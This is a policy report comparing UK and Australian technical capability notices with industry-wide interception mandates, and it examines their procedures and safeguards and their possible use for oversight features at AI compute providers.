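# Technical capability notices in the UK and Australia as an alternative to industry-wide mandates for compute providers

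## What is a technical capability notice, and what is it an alternative to?

A technical capability notice is a legally binding order that requires one named company to build or keep a technical capability that the state may later use. In the United Kingdom, a senior minister gives these notices to telephone, internet and postal companies under a 2016 surveillance law. In Australia, the Attorney-General gives them to a much wider range of communications and technology businesses under a 2018 law. Because the two regimes differ, this report refers to the UK notice and the Australian notice separately.

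The powers were little known until February 2025, when the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had ordered Apple to change how its iCloud storage service protects customers' data. The government has never confirmed the order, according to *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, a question-and-answer page by Privacy International, a campaign group that is suing over the notices.

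The usual alternative to sending a notice to one company is a general law that requires a whole industry to have the capability, such as the one the United States passed for telephone carriers in 1994. People outside telecommunications are now interested in the choice between the two methods because some researchers want the companies that supply computing power for artificial intelligence to build in functions that governments could rely on.

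### Capability and access authority

Suppose the police want to listen to one person's telephone calls. The telephone company needs the equipment and staff to copy only that person's calls as they happen and deliver the copies to the police. This is a capability. The police also need permission to make the company intercept that particular person's calls at that time. This permission is called the access authority, and it is usually a warrant.

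The capability to intercept communications and the legal authority to do so can each exist without the other. A company may have all the equipment for a wiretap, but without a warrant the tap stays off. American law also requires a carrier to ensure that an interception on its switching premises can start only under a court order or other lawful authorisation, and only when one of the carrier's own employees acts to start it.

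Governments worried about the reverse case, in which a company receives a valid warrant but has no means of carrying it out. An engineer could tap an old fixed line by attaching a wire. Mobile telephones made the job harder, as *Convergence and Next Generation Networks* (2010) explains, since a user might be anywhere that the operator or its roaming partners offered service. Redesigning a network to comply with a warrant may take years, so legislators required companies to do the engineering before any warrant existed. The US telecommunications regulator, in a passage that *An Architecture for Security and Privacy in Mobile Communications* quotes, described the 1994 law as preserving an ability to wiretap "that was jeopardized by evolving technology".

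Both notice regimes keep a company's ability to help separate from the legal authority to demand that help. A UK notice ensures that a company can help with warrants and similar authorisations, but the authorities must still obtain those. An Australian notice has no effect to the extent that it would require a company to do something for which the agency would need a warrant.

Defenders of such powers can fairly point out that no customer's data moves until that second decision. Critics answer that the first decision already does harm. Privacy International argues that a weakness built into an encrypted service will attract hackers, who will eventually get in, whichever users the government meant to target. Both points can be true, because access authority restrains the state but not thieves. The critics' objection is stronger for a means of decrypting customers' files, which is worth stealing,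 than for a record of who rented which machines, which mostly is not.

### Two ways to secure a capability in advance

An industry-wide duty, or blanket mandate, requires every company in a defined class to have a capability, without individual orders. The standard example is the U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA. It requires every telecommunications carrier to be able to isolate a subscriber's communications and call records and deliver them to a government agency that holds a court order or other lawful authorisation. CALEA excludes "information services", a category that covers storing, processing and retrieving information and so, on its face, much of what a cloud company sells.

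A technical capability notice is a targeted order, meaning a legal order addressed to one named company. Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a Secretary of State may give a notice if they consider it necessary and proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, has approved the decision. The notice can impose only the types of obligation that ministers have already listed in regulations. These may include removing encryption and similar safeguards, which the Act calls "electronic protection", if they were applied by the company or on its behalf. Companies outside the UK can also receive notices.

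Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 created three instruments. The technical capability notice is the strongest, and the other two are a voluntary request and an order for help the company can already give. Companies that can receive them include carriers, equipment makers, software developers and anyone providing an electronic service with at least one user in Australia. No notice may require a company to introduce a systemic weakness, meaning one that affects a whole class of technology.

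A country can combine industry-wide mandates with notices to individual companies, as Australia does. Its telephone and internet carriers already have a general duty to keep their services open to lawful interception. A notice cannot impose that same capability on them, so notices are for capabilities the general duty doesn't cover. The UK method is also not purely individual, because regulations first set out, for the whole industry, the obligations that a notice can impose on any one company.

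### Compute providers, and why telecommunications law comes up

A compute provider is a company that rents out large amounts of computing power, or "compute", such as a cloud company with AI data centres. The most advanced AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and developers often rent them because building a data centre costs so much up front. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators could work through these providers, because a handful of them serve many AI developers and already hold billing and technical data about what their customers run. It proposes four roles for providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying customers' activities, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

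Heim and colleagues count as "compute providers" not only firms that rent out computing power but also those that run large data centres solely for their own AI work. Otherwise, a developer could escape oversight by classing its use as internal. Some of the leading AI companies own their data centres, and a rule that applies only when someone rents out computing power would not cover them.

Telecommunications is one of several precedents for this kind of role. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks keep records and block suspicious transfers. Telecommunications law differs in that its duties extend to how equipment is designed, and some of the functions that researchers want from compute providers would also affect equipment design.

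Encryption could also leave compute providers unable to carry out a valid court order, as telephone carriers once were. In *Compute Monitoring*, a US law journal article, Lu (2025) points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and offer "confidential computing", in which the work runs inside a sealed part of the hardware that the cloud company cannot look into. A provider ordered to hand over information about a customer's work might therefore have nothing readable to give. Lu argues that making providers build a way round the encryption would revive the dispute over "backdoors", deliberate means of bypassing security, and would probably violate the US Constitution's protection against compelled speech.

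Lu also draws on US telephone cases. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a caller dials, which the telephone company records for its own business, lack the constitutional protection that the conversation has. By analogy, Lu expects that records of how much compute a customer bought and used would not be protected, but encrypted content would be. This argument concerns American law and does not settle the question in the UK or Australia. The distinction between records and content is still useful in any country, because most of what AI oversight seems to need is records.

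The comparison with wiretaps is poor in one respect. A wiretap starts with a suspect, but a government worried about powerful AI may not have one. It may only want to know whether anyone is training a model above a certain size.

### Five oversight features

An oversight feature is a technical function that lets a provider or the state see or limit how computing power is used for AI. Proposals vary, but five features cover most of what a government might ask of a compute provider:

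1. Identity checks. The provider establishes who its large customers are, including who ultimately owns them.
2. Training reports. The provider tells the government when a customer runs a very large AI training job.
3. Workload classification. The provider can tell what kind of job is running without reading the customer's code or data.
4. Suspension. The provider can stop a particular job when it receives a lawful order.
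5. Location verification. The provider can show where its chips physically are.

Identity checks come from banking, where they are called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023) proposed them for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, with a threshold of computing use so that ordinary customers would notice nothing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for checks on foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The checks are not technically hard. Their weak point is that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work over several others, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey that grades twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use.

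If a report only has to give the size of a training run, a compute provider can produce it from billing data. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim note that providers can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations. For example, a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second performs 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. A job of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would need about 2.8 million chip-hours. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would finish it in under twelve days.

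A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 went further and would have required providers to report when foreign customers trained large models with capabilities that could assist malicious cyber activity. Lu objects that providers would have to judge what a model might do, which may be impossible if the customer has encrypted everything.

Workload classification aims to distinguish training, in which a model learns, from inference, in which a finished model answers requests, and both from work unrelated to AI. It relies on physical signals such as power draw, network traffic and how hard the chips are working. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but adds that, as of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took up the matter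 in September in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They recorded 930 five-second traces of electrical current while chips ran seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs, and sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in the classifier's training data. That figure is for operators who are not disguising their work. A separate set of 680 traces covers four ways of making training look like inference. Performance against such evasion matters more for regulation, because a regulator could simply ask an honest customer what they were running.

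Suspension is the most familiar feature, as cloud companies already close accounts for fraud or non-payment. It is also the biggest difference between renting and selling chips, because a provider can switch off remote access at any moment but a seller cannot take back a chip that has left the country. Suspension is limited by jurisdiction, since a customer can move to a provider in another country or buy its own machines. Stopping one job through the provider's ordinary controls is a much smaller task than building an off-switch into the chip, which Ansari classes as still needing research.

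Location verification matters mainly for export controls, where a government wants to know that chips sold to a permitted buyer have not been moved elsewhere. In the best-developed method, a server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres, and using several servers narrows the area. Ansari reports an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

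Wiretapping separates capability from access authority, and that separation suits some of these features better than others. It suits suspension best, because the function is unused until an order names a job. Identity checks and training reports work only if they run all the time and on every customer above the threshold, so there is no later point at which a judge would consider a particular case. Classification and location checks could fit either pattern, depending on whether the provider runs them constantly or only on request.

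Legislators wrote both regimes for criminal and national security investigations, not for AI oversight. A UK notice must support warrants or authorisations for intercepting communications, interfering with equipment or obtaining communications data, including in bulk. An Australian notice must relate to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, to equally serious foreign offences, or to safeguarding national security. An official who wanted one of the five features from a compute provider would first have to connect it to one of these purposes.

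## How is a UK notice made, challenged and enforced?

A UK notice usually begins with private talks between officials and a company. If the company refuses to comply, a court can issue an injunction against it. The main rules are in sections 253 to 258A of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, and Parliament changed several of them in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list what a notice may require, and *The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025* set the deadlines for reviewing one. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) explains how the department expects to use these powers.

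This kind of order is older than the 2016 Act. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 had a section on "maintenance of interception capability", another on a Technical Advisory Board, and a provision for grants towards the costs of the interception obligations. Ministers repealed these provisions through *The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (Commencement No. 4 and Transitional and Saving Provisions) Regulations 2018*. The 2016 Act has its own versions of the Board and the payments, and adds approval by a judge.

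To see how the steps fit together, suppose a messaging company is based in Toronto and has a small London office and 20 million UK users.

### Who can receive a notice

A notice can go to a postal operator, a telecommunications operator or anyone who proposes to become one. The Toronto company is a telecommunications operator because it offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, wherever its headquarters are. A company also qualifies if it controls a system that is partly in the UK. It can also qualify if its system is entirely abroad but another company uses it to serve people in the UK.

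The definition of a telecommunications service is just as wide, because it includes helping people create, manage or store communications. Under the Home Office code, it covers web-based email, messaging apps and cloud-based services, and a hotel that gives its guests internet access may count as an operator too. It is less certain whether companies that rent out computing power for AI would count.

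Most companies that meet the definition will never receive a notice. According to the code, ministers are likely to give notices only to companies that must repeatedly act on warrants or similar authorisations.

The minister must consider the notice necessary to ensure that the company can help with warrants and authorisations under the Act, and must also consider it proportionate. The minister does not have to name a suspect or show that a crime would otherwise go unsolved. A national security notice, which is a separate order under section 252, must instead be necessary in the interests of national security and can go only to operators in the UK.

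The burden of the work a notice requires must be proportionate to what the minister wants to achieve. Parliament has widened the necessity test since 2016, so a minister can now order one operator to build something that another operator needs to comply with a warrant. This could matter where one firm has the customers and another runs the servers.

### What a notice can demand

A notice can contain only obligations that appear in the 2018 Regulations. To add a new kind of obligation, ministers would have to consult the Technical Advisory Board, the companies likely to face it and the bodies that represent them, and then get approval from both Houses of Parliament.

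The Regulations are most precise about interception. A notice could require the Toronto company to be able to intercept communications and hand over the results within one working day of receiving a copy of the warrant, unless the notice allows longer. It could also require the company to be able to intercept the communications of one in every 10,000 of its UK users at the same time. With 20 million UK users, that is 2,000 people. The minister can set a smaller number but not a larger one.

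Under other interception obligations, the company must be able to send messages to an agreed hand-over point as close to real time as is reasonably practicable. Its interception equipment must be at least as reliable as the network that carries the messages. An auditor must be able to confirm that the company intercepted only the communications the warrant describes.

A notice can also require a company to be able to supply communications data, meaning the who, when, where and how of a message but not its content. The company may have to install equipment provided by the government to do this. A third set of obligations covers equipment interference, in which agencies get into a phone, computer or network to take information from it. A notice can also require postal companies to be able to open, copy and reseal any item in the post.

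The size threshold and the power to enforce a notice abroad depend on the type of capability:

| Capability | Time allowed | Can a company with 10,000 users or fewer have to build it? | Can a UK court enforce it against a company abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception, targeted or bulk | One working day, or longer if the notice allows | No | Yes |
| Communications data, under ordinary authorisations | Set in the notice or agreed with the minister | Yes | Yes |
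| Communications data, under bulk warrants | Set in the notice or agreed with the minister | Yes | No |
| Equipment interference, targeted or bulk | Set in the notice | No | No |

Companies whose only telecommunications service is part of banking, insurance or other financial services are exempt from all of these obligations.

Encryption is the most disputed part of these notices. The Regulations require a company to remove electronic protection only where this is reasonably practicable, and a notice may instead require it to let the agency that holds the warrant do so. Under the Home Office code, such a notice "does not require the operator to remove encryption per se", only to keep the ability to do so, which follows the usual distinction between capability and authority for access.

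If the company already holds its customers' encryption keys, this distinction is reasonable and the notice changes little. But if the service is designed so that only users hold the keys, the company has to redesign it to keep an ability to decrypt. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British policy research body, explains in a 2025 briefing on the power that once a provider can unlock messages, its staff become the weakest point in the system, because criminals can threaten them and any government can send them a legal order.

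FIPR also claims that a notice gives access to the data of everyone who uses the service. This overlooks the need for a warrant or other authorisation, but FIPR's security argument does not depend on the claim.

The government partly addresses this by requiring companies to protect what they build. The code describes a long list of security measures, which officials adapt to each company. Interception systems must be separate from the company's business systems, behind a firewall or something similar. Staff who may see intercepted material need security vetting, which the government sponsors. A notice may also require regular independent tests for weaknesses. These measures make theft harder, but they can't restore a design in which nobody at the company could read the messages.

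### Consultation before the notice

The minister must consult the company before giving it a notice. According to the notices code, officials are likely to talk to the company informally long before that. Intelligence agency staff may take part, along with the National Technical Assistance Centre, the government body that gives companies guidance on interception. The formal consultation must cover the design of the capability, so that the company doesn't build something the government cannot use.

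At this stage, the Toronto company should raise any concerns about cost, feasibility or reasonableness, and any conflict with Canadian law. The code requires the minister to look for ways of complying that avoid the conflict, and to consider any concerns that the two sides fail to resolve. Officials can run the consultation, but the minister must make the final decision.

Section 255 requires the minister to take five matters into account:

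- the likely benefits of the notice
- the likely number of users of the service, if known
- whether compliance is technically feasible
- the likely cost of compliance
- any other effect on the company

If the notice would require the company to remove electronic protection, the minister must specifically consider the feasibility and cost of doing so. Section 2 of the Act separately requires the minister to consider privacy, the public interest in secure telecommunications systems, and whether a less intrusive method would work.

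The five matters barely cover the company's customers. Even a large number of users may count in favour of a notice, because under the code the figure helps the minister judge how necessary and beneficial the capability would be. For a different type of order, which makes companies retain communications data, the code also treats the number of users as a measure of intrusion. For a technical capability notice, the minister must weigh harm to customers' security under the section 2 duty. The minister may still decide to accept that risk, because the UK sections contain no equivalent of the Australian rule against systemic weaknesses.

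After consulting the company, the minister can give the notice despite its objections. Section 255 does not oblige the minister to consult the company's customers or independent security specialists, who might describe the risks more bluntly than a company that has to keep working with the Home Office.

Still, this kind of consultation has an advantage over the usual process for an industry-wide duty, in which officials consult a whole sector about a general rule. For a notice, officials must discuss one company's systems with the people who run them, so they are more likely to learn that a demand is impractical before anyone has spent money on it. The company's objections are also on record if it later asks for a review.

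### Approval by a Judicial Commissioner

Ministers present the Judicial Commissioner's approval as a central safeguard. In a written statement to the UK Parliament on 31 March 2025, the government described how the 2016 Act created a "double lock", which requires both a Secretary of State and a Judicial Commissioner to approve warrants for the most intrusive powers. Technical capability notices need the same two approvals.

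The second approval is narrower than the first. The Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality using the principles a court would apply in judicial review. Judges in those cases generally ask whether a public body acted lawfully, considered the right matters and reached a conclusion reasonably open to it, rather than what they would have decided themselves. The Act requires the Commissioner to take enough care to comply with the section 2 duties on privacy, and British courts tend to examine proportionality more closely when a decision affects human rights. The review is therefore more than a formality, but the Commissioner does not make a fresh decision.

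The procedure at this stage also favours the minister. Section 254 gives the company no right to address the Commissioner, who may know its objections only from the government's papers. If the Commissioner refuses approval, the minister receives written reasons and can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the system, to decide instead. A refusal by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner is final. The company, by contrast, cannot contest an approval until it has received the notice.

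The notice must be in writing and give the company a reasonable period to carry out each step. The minister can have it delivered to the Toronto company's London office or send it electronically. From then on, the company must comply and may not reveal that the notice exists unless the minister permits it.

### Sending the notice back for review

A company that objects can refer all or part of the notice back to the minister within a period set by regulations. It does not have to comply with the parts it has referred until the review is over.

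The minister must then consult the Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner. The Board, which includes people from industry and from the agencies that use surveillance powers, considers the technical requirements and the financial consequences for the company. The Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. At this stage the company does have a right to submit evidence to both, and both must send it their conclusions. Under the 2025 Regulations, at least seven Board members must be present for a review, with equal numbers from industry and the agencies.

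The minister can then revoke, vary or confirm the notice. To vary or confirm it, the minister needs approval from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who applies the same judicial review principles as before.

The review must take no more than 180 days, counting from the day the company refers the notice. The minister has 30 days to decide after receiving the reports from the Board and the Commissioner, so both reports must arrive by day 151 for the minister to have the full 30 days. In exceptional circumstances (the code's examples include a terrorist incident and a change of Secretary of State), the minister alone can extend the 30 days, but not past day 180. Going beyond day 180 requires the agreement of the minister, a Judicial Commissioner and the company.

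Critics object that the minister who gives a notice also decides any challenge to it. The government can reply that the minister must consult two outside bodies and needs a senior judge's approval to confirm the notice. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on which of the opinions can bind the minister.

The Commissioner's report during the review may be the most searching examination a notice receives. Section 257 requires the Commissioner to consider whether the notice is proportionate, which calls for the Commissioner's own judgement rather than a check on the minister's. But the minister only has to consider the report and can reject it. The minister does need the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval, but that decision uses the more deferential standard. The Act therefore allows the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to approve a notice that another Commissioner has just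 found disproportionate, though this would be surprising.

The Board's advice has less force. If the Board reports that the Toronto company could comply only by rebuilding its service at enormous cost, and the minister disagrees, the Board has no further say. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has technical advisers but must decide only whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, so cost and feasibility matter at that stage only as far as they affect proportionality. A company can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance powers, partly in secret.

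### The freeze on changes during a review

Before the 2024 Act, a company that referred a notice could keep changing its product, and the minister had no deadline for finishing the review. The company could in principle have removed the capability the government wanted before anyone had decided whether the notice should stand.

Now the company must not make any change to the services covered by the notice that would reduce its ability to help with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. It can make other changes, and the code allows routine security patches. The minister can ask a court to enforce this restriction.

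This might delay the company's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, by about six months. If the minister revokes the notice after the review, the company's users will have waited for nothing. In the government's favour, a Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice before any freeze can start, and the review cannot lawfully run past 180 days unless the company agrees.

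The Act is less clear about what happens if the minister misses the deadline. Section 257 suspends the duty to comply, and imposes the freeze, "until the Secretary of State has reviewed the notice", so a late review would seem to prolong both. That might not bother a company that wanted to keep its service as it was, but it would bother one that was waiting to launch a safer product.

### Notices that require advance warning

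The 2024 Act also added section 258A, which lets a minister order a company to give warning before it changes its services. The government calls this a notification notice. A company can receive one if it has ever provided help with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act, even if it isn't already under a technical capability notice.

The duty applies to changes that would have a material effect on the company's ability to help the authorities. Examples in the 2025 Regulations include closing a service and shortening how long a company keeps data. The duty does not cover changes by companies that serve 10,000 people or fewer, or software fixes that leave the intended functions unchanged, although under the code it might cover a decision to add encryption.

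How much warning the company must give depends on the change. The code compares two companies that have kept certain data for six months, one planning to cut this to five months and the other to seven days. Both must tell the minister, but the second should do so earlier because agencies would lose much more. The minister should reply within ten working days if officials need more information.

A notification notice has fewer safeguards than a technical capability notice:

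- No Judicial Commissioner has to approve it.
- It does not expire after a fixed period.
- The company cannot refer it to the Technical Advisory Board.

The government can defend this difference by arguing that a notification notice only requires the company to supply information. The minister cannot use one to block a change. To intervene, the minister has to go through the full procedure for a technical capability notice or one of the Act's other notices.

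The difficulty comes when ministers use the two powers together. Suppose the Toronto company warns the minister that it will introduce end-to-end encryption in the spring. Officials start consulting it about a technical capability notice, a Judicial Commissioner approves the notice, and the company refers it for review. Although nobody has formally vetoed the encryption, the freeze prevents the company from introducing it until the review ends. If the minister then confirms the notice, the company may never be able to introduce it.

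The freeze starts only when the company refers a notice, so the company could still release the feature during the consultation if it had given reasonable warning. The Act does not define "reasonable", but the code suggests that the government and the company may agree in advance how much warning is enough.

### Expiry, variation and cost

Since the 2024 amendments, a technical capability notice lasts two years unless the minister renews it in the last 30 days of that period. To renew it, the minister must consult the company again and still consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve. The company can refer the renewed notice for review, as it could the original.

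A variation that adds requirements to a notice also extends it beyond the two-year limit. If the minister gave the Toronto company a notice on 1 January 2027, it would lapse at the end of December 2028. If the minister added a requirement in March 2027, a second two-year period would start when the first was due to end, so the notice could last until the end of December 2030 without a renewal. A Judicial Commissioner would have to approve the variation and consider whether the whole notice, as varied, was proportionate. But this approval would come only weeks after the first one, and the notice could then run for more than three and a half years before a judge had to review it again.

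A variation that only removes requirements does not need a judge's approval. Any variation must be necessary to secure the company's capability to help. One paragraph of the code wrongly applies the national security test to technical capability notices as well. Section 256(5) of the Act sets the test clearly, and the Act prevails over the code.

The minister must keep each notice under review and can revoke it at any time. Under the code, the minister must revoke a notice, or the relevant part of it, when it is no longer necessary. Revocation doesn't prevent the minister from giving the same company another notice later.

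The government must also contribute to the company's costs. Section 249 leaves the amount to ministers, but the contribution "must never be nil", so a company cannot be made to pay for everything, although a very small contribution would satisfy the wording. Under the code, payments can cover design, testing, staff, running costs and decommissioning, and the company must agree them with the government before it starts work. The government need not contribute when a company expands or changes its network for commercial reasons. The code's list of recoverable costs does not mention revenue lost when customers leave because they no longer trust the service, which could be the largest loss for an encrypted messaging company.

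### Enforcement, and its limits abroad

If the Toronto company ignores the notice, the minister can bring civil proceedings. A court in England can grant an injunction, and one in Scotland can order the company to perform its duty. Sections 253 to 258A set no fines and create no criminal offence, but a company that defied an injunction would risk contempt of court.

A minister can give a notice to a company anywhere in the world, but can enforce only some notices outside the UK. Section 255 allows proceedings against a company abroad if the notice relates to interception warrants or to ordinary authorisations for communications data. It does not cover notices for equipment interference or bulk communications data. The minister could therefore lawfully order the Toronto company to prepare to help agencies get into its users' phones, and the Act would require it to comply, but no UK court could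 enforce that duty while the company was outside the UK.

Even where the Act allows proceedings, an injunction is most useful against a company with something to lose in Britain. The Toronto company has an office in London and 20 million British users, so it would probably take a court order seriously. A company with no staff or property in the UK might not, and the minister might then need a foreign court to cooperate.

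Canadian law could complicate matters further if it prohibited what the notice required. Officials are supposed to deal with such conflicts during consultation and, under the code, to help the company find a workaround. If they cannot find one, the company has to choose which country's law to break, unless it can persuade the minister or a court to relent. The sections on notices contain no express defence for a company that would break another country's law by complying.

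## How do Australia's requests and notices work?

Australian agencies can ask a company for help, order it to give help it can already give, or have the Attorney-General order it to build a new capability. Unlike in the UK, no judge has to approve any of these steps, but Australian law sets tighter limits on what a notice can demand, especially on encryption. The rules are in Part 15 of the Commonwealth of Australia's *Telecommunications Act 1997* (1997), which the Assistance and Access Act 2018 inserted.

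Parliament finished the 2018 Act in a rush. Hastie (2019), who then chaired the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS), described the timetable in a speech two months later. The committee tabled its report on the bill, with 17 recommendations, on 5 December 2018. It had no time to write its usual commentary explaining what the recommendations meant. Parliament received and passed the amendments the next day, its last sitting day of the year. The amendments included the definition of a systemic weakness, which lawyers and technologists have argued about ever since.

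### The three instruments

The Toronto messaging company would come under Part 15 if it had a single user in Australia. Part 15 has no exemption for small services, whereas the UK has a threshold of 10,000 users. It lists fifteen kinds of business, from telephone carriers to makers of phone components. The list also covers anyone who installs or maintains customers' equipment, which would seem to include phone repair shops. Anything an agency asks for must relate to the activities that put the company on the list.

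A technical assistance request is voluntary, and the agency must tell the company so. Four kinds of body can make one:

- ASIO, the domestic security service
- the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, which gathers intelligence abroad
- the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security
- the "interception agencies", meaning police forces and the crime and anti-corruption commissions

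The permitted purposes of a request depend on which agency makes it. ASIO can make a request only to safeguard national security, and the police only to enforce the law on serious offences. The foreign intelligence service can also seek help that serves Australia's foreign relations or "national economic wellbeing", and the Signals Directorate can seek help with the security of electronic information. A request lasts 90 days unless it sets its own end date, and there is no limit on how late that date can be.

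An agency can use a request to ask a company for help or for a new capability. If the Toronto company agrees to build one, the agency gets a capability it would otherwise need the Attorney-General to order, and the request needs no ministerial approval, fixed consultation period or outside assessment. The company may be paid under a contract, and it gains immunity from civil claims over what it does in accordance with the request. Its customers therefore can't sue it if that help harms them, even though they never agreed to the request. The agency head must still consider the request reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible, and the bans on creating systemic weaknesses and on replacing a warrant also apply.

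A technical assistance notice is compulsory. Only the head of ASIO or of an interception agency can issue one, and only to enforce the law on serious offences, in Australia or abroad, or to safeguard national security. It can require only help of the kinds that Part 15 lists, such as:

- supplying technical information
- installing or testing software
- helping an agency get into a device or service
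- changing a feature of a service
- hiding the fact that an agency has acted covertly, although the company doesn't have to lie

Agency heads can delegate this power. In a state police force, a superintendent could sign a notice, although the force first needs the approval of the Commissioner of the Australian Federal Police. The agency must consult the company unless the matter is urgent, but there is no minimum consultation period. A notice lasts 90 days by default and 12 months at most, unless the company agrees to extend it.

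A technical assistance notice must not be directed towards making a company capable of giving help. That requires a technical capability notice, which only the Attorney-General can give, for the same purposes. If the Toronto company already holds a suspect's login records, an assistance notice can require it to hand them over under a warrant or other authority. If it would have to write new software to collect them, the agency should ask for a capability notice. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because the help that an assistance notice can require includes "installing software" and "modifying a service". An agency could therefore describe a fairly large piece of engineering as help with one case.

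### How the Attorney-General gives a capability notice

The head of ASIO or of an interception agency first asks the Attorney-General for a notice. The Attorney-General then sends the company a written consultation notice that sets out the proposal and invites a submission. The company must have at least 28 days to reply, so if the Toronto company received its consultation notice on 1 March 2027, it would normally have until at least 29 March. The Attorney-General must consider any submission that arrives in time.

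The Attorney-General can shorten the 28-day consultation period if the matter is urgent or if 28 days would be impracticable, and the company can waive the 28 days. In all three cases, the Attorney-General must still put the proposal in writing and consider any response from the company.

Before the time limit runs out, the company can demand an independent assessment of whether the Attorney-General should give the notice. The Attorney-General must then appoint two assessors. One must hold a security clearance and have enough technical knowledge to judge whether the notice would create a systemic weakness. The other must be a former judge with five years' service on one of Australia's higher courts or a district court.

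The assessors must consult the company and the agency that wants the capability. They consider five questions:

- whether the notice would break the ban on systemic weaknesses, which must carry the greatest weight
- whether its requirements are reasonable and proportionate
- whether compliance is practicable
- whether compliance is technically feasible
- whether the notice is the least intrusive measure that would work

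The assessors give their report to the Attorney-General, the company and the relevant watchdog. The watchdog is the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security for ASIO, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman for police and other interception agencies.

The Attorney-General must consider the report but can reject it. But the Attorney-General would find it hard to ignore a finding that the notice would create a systemic weakness, because a notice has no legal effect to the extent that it requires such a weakness. The company would also have a copy of the finding if the government later took the company to court.

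This timing is better for a company than the UK's, where the review and the freeze on changes come only after the minister has given the notice. In Australia, the assessment comes first, so the company has nothing to comply with until it is over. However, the assessors only have to report "as soon as practicable", and the Act doesn't expressly require the Attorney-General to wait for them. A court would probably hold that the Attorney-General must wait, since it makes little sense to assess whether to give a notice that the company has already received.

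The Attorney-General also needs the approval of the Communications Minister, who must consider the aims of the notice, the company's legitimate interests and the effect on the efficiency and international competitiveness of the Australian telecommunications industry. The Attorney-General can argue for the notice in person or on paper, and the minister can approve it orally, as long as a written record follows within 48 hours. This step requires a Cabinet minister to consider industry's interests, but it is a weak protection for customers because the list of matters the minister must consider does not mention privacy or security, and the assessors do not have to send the minister their report.

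A notice lasts 180 days unless it sets an expiry date, which can be up to 12 months after the Attorney-General issues the notice. The Attorney-General can extend it by up to 12 months at a time, but only if the company agrees. Refusing gives the company limited protection, because the Attorney-General can issue a new notice in the same terms when the old one expires.

The replacement also comes with fewer protections if it is substantially the same as the old notice and takes over immediately. The Attorney-General must consult the company but need not send a formal consultation notice or allow 28 days. The company also loses its right to an assessment, which depends on receiving a consultation notice. A company that doesn't ask for an assessment the first time may therefore never get one, however often the Attorney-General replaces the notice. The Communications Minister must still approve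 each replacement.

The Attorney-General can vary a notice after a similar consultation. If the change is more than minor, the company can ask for an assessment, but only of whether the varied notice would break the ban on systemic weaknesses. Unlike in the UK, a variation cannot make a notice last longer.

### The test for a notice

The Attorney-General must be satisfied that a notice's requirements are reasonable and proportionate, and that compliance is practicable and technically feasible. A demand could be technically feasible but not practicable, for example if the Toronto company could meet it only by rebuilding its service. If the Attorney-General later concludes that a notice no longer meets these conditions, they must revoke it.

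When deciding whether a notice is reasonable and proportionate, the Attorney-General must consider the interests of national security and law enforcement, the company's legitimate interests, whether there are other ways of achieving the aim, whether the requirements are necessary, and the community's legitimate expectations about privacy and cybersecurity. The Attorney-General must also consider whether another form of industry assistance would intrude less on people the agencies have no interest in. An agency doesn't have to try a voluntary request before seeking a notice, but this factor should lead it to favour a request if that would protect those people better.

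The five matters the UK minister must consider barely cover customers, so the Australian list is an improvement. But the Australian test depends on what the Attorney-General is satisfied of, and a court reviewing the decision would be reluctant to substitute its own view.

A notice "has no effect" to the extent that it requires a systemic weakness, takes the place of a warrant or imposes a prohibited interception capability, whatever the Attorney-General believed. These limits are a company's strongest legal grounds for resisting a notice, so their exact wording is important.

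### The ban on systemic weaknesses

Part 15 prohibits any request or notice that would in effect make a company build a systemic weakness or a systemic vulnerability into a form of electronic protection. The two terms have almost identical definitions. A systemic weakness "affects a whole class of technology", but the term excludes a weakness that the company selectively introduces into "target technology", which is technology connected with a particular person. The agency need not know who the person is.

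The ban also covers building any new ability to decrypt, and any action that would make systemic methods of encryption or authentication less effective. It still applies to a weakness that affects only target technology if the company's actions would be likely to jeopardise the security of anyone else's information. Under Part 15, that means creating a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access otherwise secure information. A notice also cannot stop a company from fixing a systemic weakness.

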